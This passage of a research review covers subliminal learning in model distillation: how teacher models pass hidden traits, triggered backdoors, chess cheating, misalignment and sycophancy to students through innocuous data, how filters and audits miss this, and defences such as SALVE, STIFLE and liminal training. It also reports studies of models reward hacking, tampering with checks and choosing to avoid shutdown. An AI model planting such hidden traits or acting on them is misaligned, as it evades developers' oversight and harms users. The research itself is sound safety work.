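If the letter-counting student had only learned to take more care, a good prompt should produce much of the same improvement. The researchers tried different prompts, including a warning that the model tends to undercount, and the best raised accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%. Prompts did no better with the random function. Even with 128 solved examples in the prompt, the model's average error was larger than if it had always answered with the average.

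Steering vectors are a stronger test, because if the single-vector account of subliminal learning is right, one vector should reproduce most of what the student learned. The researchers froze the original model and trained a vector of 2,048 numbers on correct answers to each task. They added it at one layer, to the last token of the prompt. Training on correct answers gave the vector an advantage over the student, which never saw any.

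| Test | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random function, whole numbers (R²) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Random function, 0.5 added to each input (R²) | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Random function, inputs written as words (R²) | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Letter counting, counts of 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Letter counting, counts of 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% | Not given |

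The vector did as well as the student on whole numbers. When 0.5 was added to each input, placing it between the values in the training data, the student and the teacher each kept about three quarters of their R², but the vector kept less than a third. This suggests that the student learned a rough copy of the teacher's method, while the vector fitted the whole-number examples more narrowly.

Counts from 11 to 15 were outside the training range of both the teacher and the vector. The student got some of them right, while the original model scored 0.1% and the vector got none right.

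The comparison covers only one kind of vector. Training could change how the student processes every token at many layers, so vectors added in more places might have come closer to matching the effect of training. Even so, these results are the best evidence that subliminal learning can pass on more than a single fixed direction.

### Maths from science questions

Skills also spread in on-policy distillation, a common method in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the tokens in those answers. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students this way on one subject and tested them on others.

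In one run, a teacher specialised in maths supervised a small student only on science questions and instruction-following tasks. The researchers had removed science questions labelled as mathematics. The student's average score on five maths tests still rose from 8.8% to 17.5%, close to the teacher's 19.3%.

A student came close to its teacher's scores across subjects mainly when both came from the same base model. When the teacher came from a different base model, the student improved mostly in the subject it trained on, even if that teacher was stronger. Students could also pick up weaknesses. One maths teacher was worse at science than its student, and training on its maths supervision lowered the student's science score.

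Li and colleagues also found that maths problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved. The student can't have learned correct answers from the unsolved problems, so it was probably learning how the teacher reasons.

This isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense, because the students already had some skill at maths, and answers to science questions contain calculations and step-by-step reasoning. The result is weaker evidence of hidden transfer than the letter-counting experiment, but it shows that skills spread between subjects under a method that developers use.

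### Conditional habits and cheating

Models can pass on tendencies more complicated than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* trained three teachers in the conditional habit mentioned earlier, answering in French only when a prompt contains a female name. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students) and on 0% of the others. For female names that the teachers hadn't trained on, the rate was 20.2%.

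In an earlier and smaller test, students picked up a teacher's trait but not the condition attached to it. In the forum post *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, Sudarsh Kunnavakkam and a co-author trained a teacher to talk about owls only if the prompt began with the word "mango". Students trained on the teacher's ordinary answers named owls more often than control students did, whether or not the prompt contained "mango".

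The difference may come from how the teachers behaved without their triggers. The mango teacher sometimes talked about owls even when the trigger word was absent. The researchers removed those answers, but the teacher's behavior had never fully depended on the trigger. The French teachers always answered in English when there was no female name.

A tendency to cheat can pass through number lists too. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a chess benchmark in which a model can win only by cheating. Its three students tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. The rates are rough because each student played only 64 games, but each of the three tried to cheat in at least half of its games.

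The original model sometimes cheated, so the students mainly became more inclined to do something they could already do. The teacher's cheating came from a single steering vector, which shows that a multi-step behaviour can depend on one direction in the model's activations.

### Facts the student never saw

A student can learn facts that its teacher memorised even if those facts never appear in its training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed this with random facts, which can't be inferred from one another. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and assigned each one a random class from 1,000. A teacher based on GPT-2, a small early language model, memorised the list. Students then trained on the teacher's probabilities for part of it and took a test on the rest:

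| Share of the list in the student's training | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

The simplest case the researchers studied, a linear classifier, shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has two classes and 1,600 weights. Its score for an input x is z = w · x, and the sign of z gives the class. Such a teacher can memorise random classes for up to about 3,100 inputs. Suppose it has memorised 2,500 and the student is given the exact scores for 2,000 of them. The student then has 2,000 linear equations for 1,600 unknown weights, so it can solve for the weights and classify the other 500 inputs exactly as the teacher does. The classes alone would give only the sign of each score, which is not enough to recover the weights.

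In larger networks, the leak depends on the temperature τ, which controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities are spread:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where zₖ is the teacher's logit for class k. If two classes have logits of 10 and 4, the first gets 99.8% of the probability at τ = 1 but only 57% at τ = 20. A very low temperature removes almost everything except the winning class. A high one, such as the 20 used with GPT-2, keeps more information about the other classes, although an extremely high one would make all classes look alike.

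Much of the information about a class is in the probabilities the teacher gives that class on examples of other classes. In a small network with 100 classes, Behrens and Zdeborová removed every example of one class from the student's training data, and the student still recognised held-out examples of that class well. When they instead kept those examples but deleted the class's probability from the teacher's outputs on all other examples, accuracy on that class fell sharply.

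Students can also learn a teacher's facts without learning the related skill. The researchers trained teachers to add numbers modulo 113, meaning that the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. They stopped some teachers after they had memorised their training sums but before they had learned to add. At a high temperature, students given enough of these teachers' data copied them closely. They learned the memorised sums that had been left out of their own training, but the close copying also kept them from learning to add, so they were no better than their teachers at other sums. At a low temperature, a student with enough data could learn to add even though its teacher couldn't.

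The ICLR 2026 version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* points out that this kind of leakage raises privacy concerns. A company that withholds sensitive records from a student's training could still expose them through the teacher's probabilities. However, the students were trained and tested on the same task, so the experiments don't show facts passing through unrelated text. The closest case in subliminal learning is the false sentence about Barack Obama mentioned earlier.

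Results for ordinary text are more reassuring. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* reports that distilled students memorised less than half as much training data as models trained with standard fine-tuning. Students trained on sampled text inherited 2.7 times as many teacher-specific examples as students trained on probabilities. A teacher's sampled text may contain a memorised passage word for word, whereas one random class label can't be used to predict another, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the results with random facts.

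### Sampled text or the teacher's probabilities

What passes depends heavily on whether the student sees only the teacher's choices or also its probabilities:

| What the teacher passes on | Sampled tokens or plain labels | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency: French after a female name | 8.5% to 17.0%, with 4.5 million lists | 23.5%, with 90,000 lists |
| Tendency: cheating at chess | Not reported | 58.3%, up from 10.9% |
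| Strengthened skill: letter counting | Up to 59.8%, from 27.3% | Not reported |
| New skill: random function (R²) | 0.00 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Fact: random class | No better than guessing | 21.3% to 65.2% |

The French result suggests that the new skill might also pass through sampled tokens with more data. The habit of answering in French did so with 50 times as many lists, and the student first answered in French only after about 3.4 million examples. If the random function needed a similar increase, the researchers would have had to generate more than 12 million word lists. More sampled text can't help with random class labels, because those labels contain no information about the missing ones.

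The transfer of misalignment depends less on training the student on the teacher's probabilities. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers that gave harmful answers about medicine or sport, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. Students did so 57.6% of the time after training on the teachers' filtered text, 67.2% after on-policy distillation and 71.5% after training on the teachers' full probabilities for their own text.

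The prompts mattered more than the method. With maths problems instead of more varied prompts, the rates fell to between about a quarter and a third. Askin and colleagues also trained students on the teachers' probabilities for the maths dataset's own correct answers, which the teachers hadn't written. These students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. Checking the text for signs of harm would have revealed nothing, because the supervision came entirely from the probabilities.

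Those probabilities can contain plain hints even when the text doesn't. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* examined a teacher with a preference for bears as it scored unrelated text. Bear-related words appeared among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. When the researchers removed animal names from the student's loss, much less of the preference passed, though some still did. Such hints are less likely to explain how the random function passed, because *Beyond Owls* removed numbers and related words from the probabilities.

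Some developers keep only the teacher's most likely tokens to save storage and computing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that this strengthened the transfer of the bear preference, which was greatest with 5 to 30 tokens. Behrens and Zdeborová found that deleting even the smallest of 100 probabilities could sharply reduce the student's accuracy on memorised facts. The experiments used very different models, but they suggest that this shortcut may block facts while passing on tendencies, the opposite of what a developer would need to transfer knowledge without dispositions.

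## Can developers detect or prevent it?

Reading the training data does not reliably reveal a subliminal trait, because the trait lies in how often the teacher writes certain tokens. If a teacher prompted to love owls chooses 087 over 412 in 55% of cases, and a neutral model does so in 50%, a single choice is almost no evidence about the teacher. Ten thousand choices would typically make the data about e⁵⁰ times as probable under the owl prompt as under a neutral one. A filter that checks each list separately does not combine this evidence across lists.

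Showing a model many examples at once doesn't help much either. In the first study, models given examples of the data in their prompts failed to find the traits reliably, according to the news site The Decoder. In Long and Paulo's experiment, the numbers were random, so they contained no trait to find.

Removing the trait's name from the training targets may not stop transmission either. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* tested this with names of companies and similar entities, using students trained on the teacher's probabilities. Even with the name left out of the loss, the students' probability of producing it in new text rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level. The students had learned from words whose output vectors resemble the missing name's.

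Filters also work poorly on ordinary data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three behaviours that Google's Gemini showed after fine-tuning on example answers, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly artificial test. They traced these two behaviours largely to the model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. They consider seven possible explanations for the filters' failure, including subliminal learning and the filters missing very mild examples of the behaviour.

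Other methods examine how the data changes a model, or limit that change. They differ mainly in what a developer must already have:

| Method | What the developer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE: find a prompt that explains the data | The data and the base model's weights | Training a soft prompt and testing hundreds of wordings |
| Weight lens: match the student's weight change to words | The base model and the student | The student must train first |
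| STIFLE: find what many weight changes share | Several datasets from one teacher | A training run for each dataset |
| Liminal training: keep early predictions close to the base model's | The base model | Weaker skills in some students |
| Layer freezing | A choice of layers | Weaker skills as more layers are frozen |
| Trait-direction control | The trait | Building and monitoring a measure of it |
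| Inoculation prompting | The trait | The behaviour may return under a similar prompt |

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, searches for a system prompt under which the original model would have written the data. The method rests on an argument that the data identifies the teacher's prompt. Let s* be that prompt and s any other candidate. The original model's average loss on the teacher's replies, when it has the prompt s, is

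L(s) = average over x of [H(P(· | x, s*)) + D(P(· | x, s*) ‖ P(· | x, s))].

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the teacher's replies are and doesn't depend on s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two prompts lead to the same predictions and positive otherwise. Therefore, no prompt can have a lower loss than s*.

Another prompt could tie with s* only if it led to exactly the same predictions for every request. Hu and colleagues rule this out by extending a theorem that different inputs almost never put a language model in exactly the same internal state. However, "You adore cats" might have a loss so close to that of "You love cats" that no realistic dataset could separate them. The proof also assumes unlimited replies, with no filtering. In practice, a search can be expected to find, at best, a prompt with a similar meaning.

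Finding even that is difficult, because the number of possible prompts is enormous and small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. SALVE has three steps:

1. Learn a soft prompt. A model converts each token of an ordinary prompt into a vector. The researchers put 128 adjustable vectors in place of the system prompt, freeze the model's weights, and use gradient descent to find the vectors that best predict the data. The vectors needn't correspond to real words.
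2. Put the soft prompt into words. With the soft prompt still in place, the researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt. It often describes the trait, but sometimes gives a stock reply such as "You are a helpful assistant".
3. Search for the wording with the lowest loss. The model writes 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best wordings so far. The researchers use each of the 64 results as an ordinary system prompt, measure its loss on 256 training examples, and keep the best four. After 12 rounds, they choose the wording with the lowest loss from any round.

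Hu and colleagues tested the method on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with four different favourite animals, running it five times for each animal. The recovered prompt contained the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. The loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the teachers' own prompts, so the recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap. A model named the animal 88% of the time with a recovered prompt, compared with 98% with the original prompt.

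An earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words, but without the sentence-by-sentence search, succeeded in seven of the 20 runs. Seven other search methods never produced a prompt that named the animal. One of them reached a loss of 0.452, close to SALVE's, but its prompts were gibberish. Another, which had GPT-5.4-mini read examples and propose prompts, produced generic instructions about number puzzles. The search mattered less than the soft prompt in this test, since generating many complete wordings of the soft prompt and keeping the best one also worked in 18 runs.

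As Hu and colleagues mixed more unbiased numbers into the data, the prompts that SALVE recovered stopped naming the animal at about the same point as students stopped acquiring the preference. But a positive result doesn't mean that a student will acquire the trait, as the Llama students showed.

The method was much less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a system prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search tested a prompt that named the animal but discarded it because a more general one had a lower loss. A single prompt can express only part of what fine-tuning does, and the trait may not be the part that best explains the data.

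Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on preference data chosen by logit-linear selection. They selected 25,000 of 740,000 response pairs to make a model either sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, or misaligned. One language model read each prompt SALVE recovered and predicted five ways a student's behaviour might have changed, and another checked whether any prediction matched the real trait. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs scored highly. Scores for randomly chosen pairs were close to zero.

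Some of the recovered prompts would have been hard to use without already knowing the trait. One for the sycophancy data included a promise only to compliment the user, but also a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs", so a developer would have to test for both. Another was a request for a playful tone and short sentences, with no hint of sycophancy. All of these datasets were built to contain a trait, whereas an ordinary dataset has many legitimate features that a recovered prompt could describe instead.

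### Reading the trait from the student's weights

After training, a developer can examine the student instead of the data. Amjith and colleagues developed a weight lens, based on the logit lens, which uses a model's output layer to translate activations from an earlier layer into words. The weight lens translates the student's LoRA update into words, using word directions computed from the base model. It identified nearly every student's trait, including some, such as colours, that barely showed in generated images.

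This takes little compute once the student exists, and it doesn't require the teacher or a second model trained to interpret weights. But the traits were animals, colours, art styles, patterns and everyday objects, which all have names. A tendency to agree with a user's mistakes might not match any single word.

In *Channel Location*, students acquired about 63% of a teacher's sycophancy even though the researchers had removed words of agreement and correction from the loss. Four kinds of audit missed the change in two model families. The paper's detection tool, distill-lint, looks for tokens that have become unusually probable and tests whether the output layer is responsible. It can find a hidden preference for a company's name, but a clean result is not evidence that the student lacks a more complicated trait.

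The same paper also includes an attempt to predict transfer before training, using the cosine similarity between the student's first update and the teacher's weight change. In a small image network, this measure predicted the strength of transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95. It didn't provide a usable test for language models, where a low score could falsely reassure a developer.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

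*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, published in October 2026, describes a method called STIFLE that needs no guess about the trait. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects all of its data in much the same way, while the skills in the data vary from task to task. The researchers fine-tune the same base model separately on each of m datasets from the teacher and record the weight changes Δ₁, …, Δₘ. They then compute the average change Δ̄ and the covariance matrix S, which records how the changes vary between datasets. The estimated trait direction is

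û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the components that vary more between datasets, relative to those that vary less. Suppose four weight changes have trait components of 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1, and skill components of 2, 10, 2 and 10. Their average is (1, 6), which points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16, and the two components are uncorrelated, so S⁻¹Δ̄ is (1/0.01, 6/16) = (100, 0.375), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

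To interpret the direction, a developer exaggerates it in the student and watches what changes. The edited weights are

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û.

At α = 1, this removes the student's movement along û. Much larger values push the student far the other way. With α between about 5 and 8, the students mentioned the teacher's animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could notice this without knowing to ask about animals. At higher values, the output became incoherent.

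The researchers tested the method on ten kinds of task written by the same Qwen teacher, including number lists, names, news summaries and mathematical reasoning. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the animal preference and left performance on the task almost unchanged.

These conditions were favourable because the teacher had the same system prompt for every task, which helps to make the trait consistent, and because good performance on the number and word lists meant only following the required format. For m datasets, the theory allows at most m − 2 shared skill directions (seven for nine datasets), but a large collection of real tasks might share many more. The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to decide whether that direction represents a trait or something useful.

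SALVE, released the month before the paper, and liminal training don't require knowing the trait, although the paper claims that all earlier defences do. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda have since presented another unsupervised method, GradDiff, in *GhostBusters*. They report that it identified the hidden trait in a set of test data from poisoned and clean teachers.

### Limiting what the student learns

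Liminal training tries to prevent the transfer without first identifying the trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty when the student's predictions differ from the base model's:

loss = prediction loss + λ(t) · D(P_base ‖ P_student).

They calculate the penalty on the same replies the student trains on. The penalty's weight, λ, is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero by the end of the third. This keeps the student close to the base model during the first pass and lets it learn more freely later.

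The main test used worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written by teachers with a favourite animal. Yanagisawa and colleagues measured the probability that a student would begin its answer with the animal's name, averaged over checkpoints during training. They also measured accuracy on new problems. The table gives both changes in percentage points:

| Student | Preference, ordinary training | Preference, liminal training | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, liminal training |
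|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.03 | −0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | −0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |

Gemma is the important case because the other students acquired so little of the preference that there was hardly anything to prevent. Liminal training removed about two thirds of the effect in Gemma without reducing its improvement in mathematics. In Llama, it prevented about half a point of preference but reduced the improvement in mathematics by 7.3 points. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on number lists, its preference rose by 9.1 points after ordinary training and 0.1 after liminal training, but number lists teach no useful skill, so this test can't show whether the penalty would damage one.

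The penalty also worked when applied only during the first pass. Applying it only during the last pass, or increasing it throughout training, gave a worse balance between learning mathematics and avoiding the preference. This suggests that preventing a student from acquiring the trait is easier than removing it later. In another experiment, students learned mathematics from solutions written in French but still mostly answered English questions in English.

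Liminal training helps because it penalises any departure from the base model's predictions on the teacher's text. Low LoRA rank and penalties on the weights, which can strengthen subliminal learning, limit how the student can imitate the teacher but still reward it for doing so. In the owl experiment, the student learns the preference through the departure that liminal training penalises. With mathematical reasoning, it learns the skill that way too. The method therefore depends on the student learning the skill more readily than the trait once the penalty fades, which isn't guaranteed for other skills and traits.

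Yanagisawa and colleagues compared liminal training with two simpler remedies. Freezing some of the student's layers only partly reduced the preference, and the student learned less mathematics as more layers were frozen. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data often left the preference in place. Having the teacher paraphrase its data is even less promising, because the teacher's paraphrases can also carry a trait.

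A developer who knows which trait to worry about can use a narrower penalty. Liu and colleagues use a fixed set of test texts to estimate how far a student has moved in the trait's direction, δ, and add this term to its loss:

λ[max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²].

The penalty is zero while δ stays between the two limits, so it restricts the student only when the student drifts too far towards or away from the trait. When the teacher was malicious, the penalty lowered the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. Constructing δ requires a prompt that describes the trait, so the method can't protect against a trait that nobody suspects. Masking divergence tokens and removing a known steering vector have the same limitation.

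### Inoculation prompts and the danger of clean data

Inoculation prompting also requires knowing the trait, but is much simpler. The developer states the unwanted trait in the system prompt during training and removes it when people use the model. A student told to love owls has less to learn from an owl-loving teacher, because the prompt already accounts for the teacher's choices. If the prompt is exactly the teacher's own, the student's expected loss is already at its minimum, by the same argument that underlies SALVE, so training on unfiltered replies doesn't push its weights in any direction on average. A developer could in principle use SALVE to find a suitable prompt.

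The weakness of inoculation prompting is that the student may learn to show the trait whenever a similar prompt appears, as models trained on insecure code did when told that they were evil. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make this worse. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant passes the test for a task without doing the task properly. An inoculation prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training.

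The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary assistant prompt. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one. Under a different prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt, it rose to 9.5%. A developer who had tested the reward-hacking examples separately would have concluded that they were almost harmless.

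These figures come from three runs for each mixture, each measured when misalignment was highest during training. The training examples also showed the cheating openly, so this wasn't subliminal learning. But Clarke and colleagues found a larger effect with number lists. They told a teacher to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

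More training wasn't the reason. A student that trained on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps never answered in German, and training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists produced at most 4% German answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the student could link German to either. The task makes up much more of each example than the name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller adjustment, which training favours. Ordinary questions then produce no German because they contain no number task. Clean examples contain the same task without German, which makes the name the better explanation.

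In the model, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation with the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)],

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. Adding the same number of unrelated examples, with q = 0, changes nothing.

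Several results fit this account. Removing all the names eliminated the German answers, and so did replacing the clean number lists with general instructions. But the equation implies that poisoned data alone should never have much effect, and a Gemma student learned the German habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean ones. The equation is therefore better at explaining why clean data can help a trait appear than at predicting when clean data is necessary.

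It also explains why dilution usually weakened the preference in the owl experiments. Those lists had no name or other feature to distinguish biased examples from clean ones, so the clean lists contradicted the biased ones. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that transfer nearly disappears when a quarter of such data comes from an unbiased teacher.

Real training sets may well contain unintended triggers. If one specialised teacher writes all the medical answers and others write the rest, the subject of medicine could act as a trigger, like the name Michael, and the student might show the first teacher's faults only when discussing medicine. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising templates and tags that reveal which model wrote an example, though they haven't tested this. Developers can't standardise the subject of an example in the same way, so they would also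 need to test the finished student on each subject separately.

### Using a different base model

The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher that doesn't share the student's base model. Number lists pass on traits strongly between copies of one model but hardly at all between different models. Developers can take this precaution without knowing what the trait is or changing how they train. Those who use a large model to train a smaller one often do this already. It is riskier to have one fine-tuned version of a model write training data for the next.

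It has a cost, because useful skills also spread less widely from a teacher with a different base model, as Li and colleagues found.

The protection is also much weaker outside number lists. Hu and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B, a small model, to select preference data for sycophancy and misalignment, then trained five models on it, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All five showed more of the intended trait than models trained on random pairs. This independently supports Aden-Ali and colleagues' claim that logit-linear selection works across model families. Rosser and colleagues cite work by Arthur Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed between models through ordinary distillation, and note that such behaviour can survive the removal of obvious examples.

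A different teacher will have faults of its own, and some may reach the student through hints in the data that any model could learn from. Using a different teacher also depends on knowing which model wrote the data, and text collected from the web rarely includes that information.

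## Can an AI be given knowledge of values without acquiring them?

The defences in the previous section aim to keep a few unwanted traits out of a student. Building an AI like the anthropologist, who understands a village's code of honour without living by it, would take much more control. The proposed assistant would learn what people value as information about the world, and its only motive would be to do what its user intends. For example, an assistant that plans a family's meals has to know that the eldest daughter is a vegetarian, but it doesn't have to object to eating meat.

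The main attraction of an assistant that knows about human values without adopting them is that developers' mistakes should be easier to correct. If they describe the values badly, the assistant ends up with a false belief, which they can correct. An assistant given the wrong values as goals may resist correction, because correction would interfere with those goals.

### Knowing what someone wants and trying to do it

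In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction or know too little about the person's preferences. Learning more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because Christiano's definition covers only motives. He called this kind of alignment "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021).

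In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant thinks its user likes apples and goes out to buy some, but the user prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wants and was only wrong about which fruit the user prefers. The proposal goes further than his definition, which doesn't require the assistant to have no values of its own.

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, so when the two don't match, the belief has to change. When the world doesn't match a desire, the person has a reason to change the world. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, he made his mistake in the shop and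 can't fix it by rewriting the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in his notes.

Under the proposal, the assistant's knowledge of human values should work like the detective's list. One way to check is to correct the assistant. If it buys apples because it believes its user likes them, it will switch once the user explains that they prefer oranges. If it has come to prefer apples itself, it may go on buying them. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases until someone corrects it.

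This distinction is harder to apply to a language model. Christiano admits that words like "motive" are hard to define for an AI, and thinks it would be a mistake to assume that an AI wants whatever its training optimised. A language model also keeps everything it has learned in the same weights, and nothing marks which of them hold beliefs and which hold desires. Developers have to judge from what the model can state or predict and what it tends to choose.

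### Three claims in the proposal

The proposal combines three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Teaching: training can give a model accurate knowledge of what people value.
2. Separation: developers can set the model's dispositions independently of that knowledge.
3. Inspection: developers can confirm, by checking the training data, that it passes on only the knowledge.

Subliminal learning hardly affects the claim that an AI can be taught facts about values. Language models routinely learn facts from text, and nothing in the owl experiments suggests that facts about values are an exception.

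Subliminal learning casts much more doubt on the inspection claim. Suppose a company wants to teach its next model about human values, so it has its current model write 100,000 neutral descriptions of what people in different countries care about. Reviewers read every description, correct the errors and remove anything that praises or condemns. If both models start from the same base model, the current model's word choices could still pass on its preferences, even though every description is accurate. The paraphrase experiments come close to this case, since a teacher model that loved dolphins passed on that preference while rewording insults to dolphins.

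The reviewers in this example did their job properly, but they could only check what the text states. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers might instead track which model wrote the data and test that model for undesirable traits. This seems sensible, but it gives up the inspection claim for a different safeguard, and the tests catch only the traits someone thinks to test for.

Using human writers or a model with a different base would reduce the problem, but logit-linear selection shows that a model can still pass on a trait through the examples it chooses.

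Subliminal learning is weaker evidence against the separation claim. If a model picks up an unwanted disposition from its training data, developers may still be able to remove it or outweigh it with later training. The owl experiments even slightly support the claim, because they show that a model's preferences can change when its training data contains no facts about the subject. But the proposal needs the reverse, where a model gains knowledge without its dispositions changing.

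### Does content need its own evidence?

Subliminal learning shows that a student model can acquire a disposition from data with no content about it, such as lists of numbers. It doesn't show whether text about a value also transmits that value. Similarly, a cold can spread between people who never mention colds, but nobody catches one by reading about it, so the two questions need to be tested separately.

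Researchers have studied this by training models on documents that describe a behaviour and then checking whether the models behave that way. A language model usually writes the documents in the style of news articles, textbook chapters or stories, and the model being trained learns to predict them like any other text. Researchers usually call this method synthetic document fine-tuning. They also call it midtraining when it comes between a model's original training on text and its training as an assistant.

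Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain most of the results below, because the writer and the student usually came from different model families. In one study, the student was trained from scratch, so it shared no starting weights with any of the writers. These experiments therefore isolate the effect of content fairly well.

### Documents that changed behaviour

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that often reward hacks and the other a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it.

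In the largest of the researchers' test models, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before training, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. In Haiku, a separate model, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. In one of the other models, the rate did not rise after training on the first set, and in another it did not fall after training on the second.

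Realistic assistant training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as deception and tampering with the code that checks an answer, but some smaller effects remained. The researchers also took models that reasoned very little about how to maximise reward after assistant training, and trained them in a setting that encouraged reward hacking. The models that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. The documents seem to have left an effect that ordinary testing would not have detected.

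In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found larger effects by adding documents from the start of a model's training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens of text each. For two of them, about 1% of this text was documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI chose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in one model's documents and the aligned alternative in the other's.

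The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and told it that it was an AI assistant. They wrote documents to match some of the scenarios and held the rest back. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Change to the training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
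| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AIs had a large effect that extended to the held-back scenarios, while the effect of documents about misaligned AIs was small and did not extend to them. The benefit of the aligned documents persisted after assistant training. When instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. Surprisingly, after assistant training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the one trained on unchanged text.

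These results may be weaker evidence about human values than they seem, because the documents described AI systems. A language model produces the assistant's behaviour by predicting what the assistant would do next, so a belief about how AI assistants behave is very close to a disposition to behave that way. A belief that most people value loyalty has no such direct connection to the assistant's behaviour. The proposal is safer if its documents describe people and leave the assistant out.

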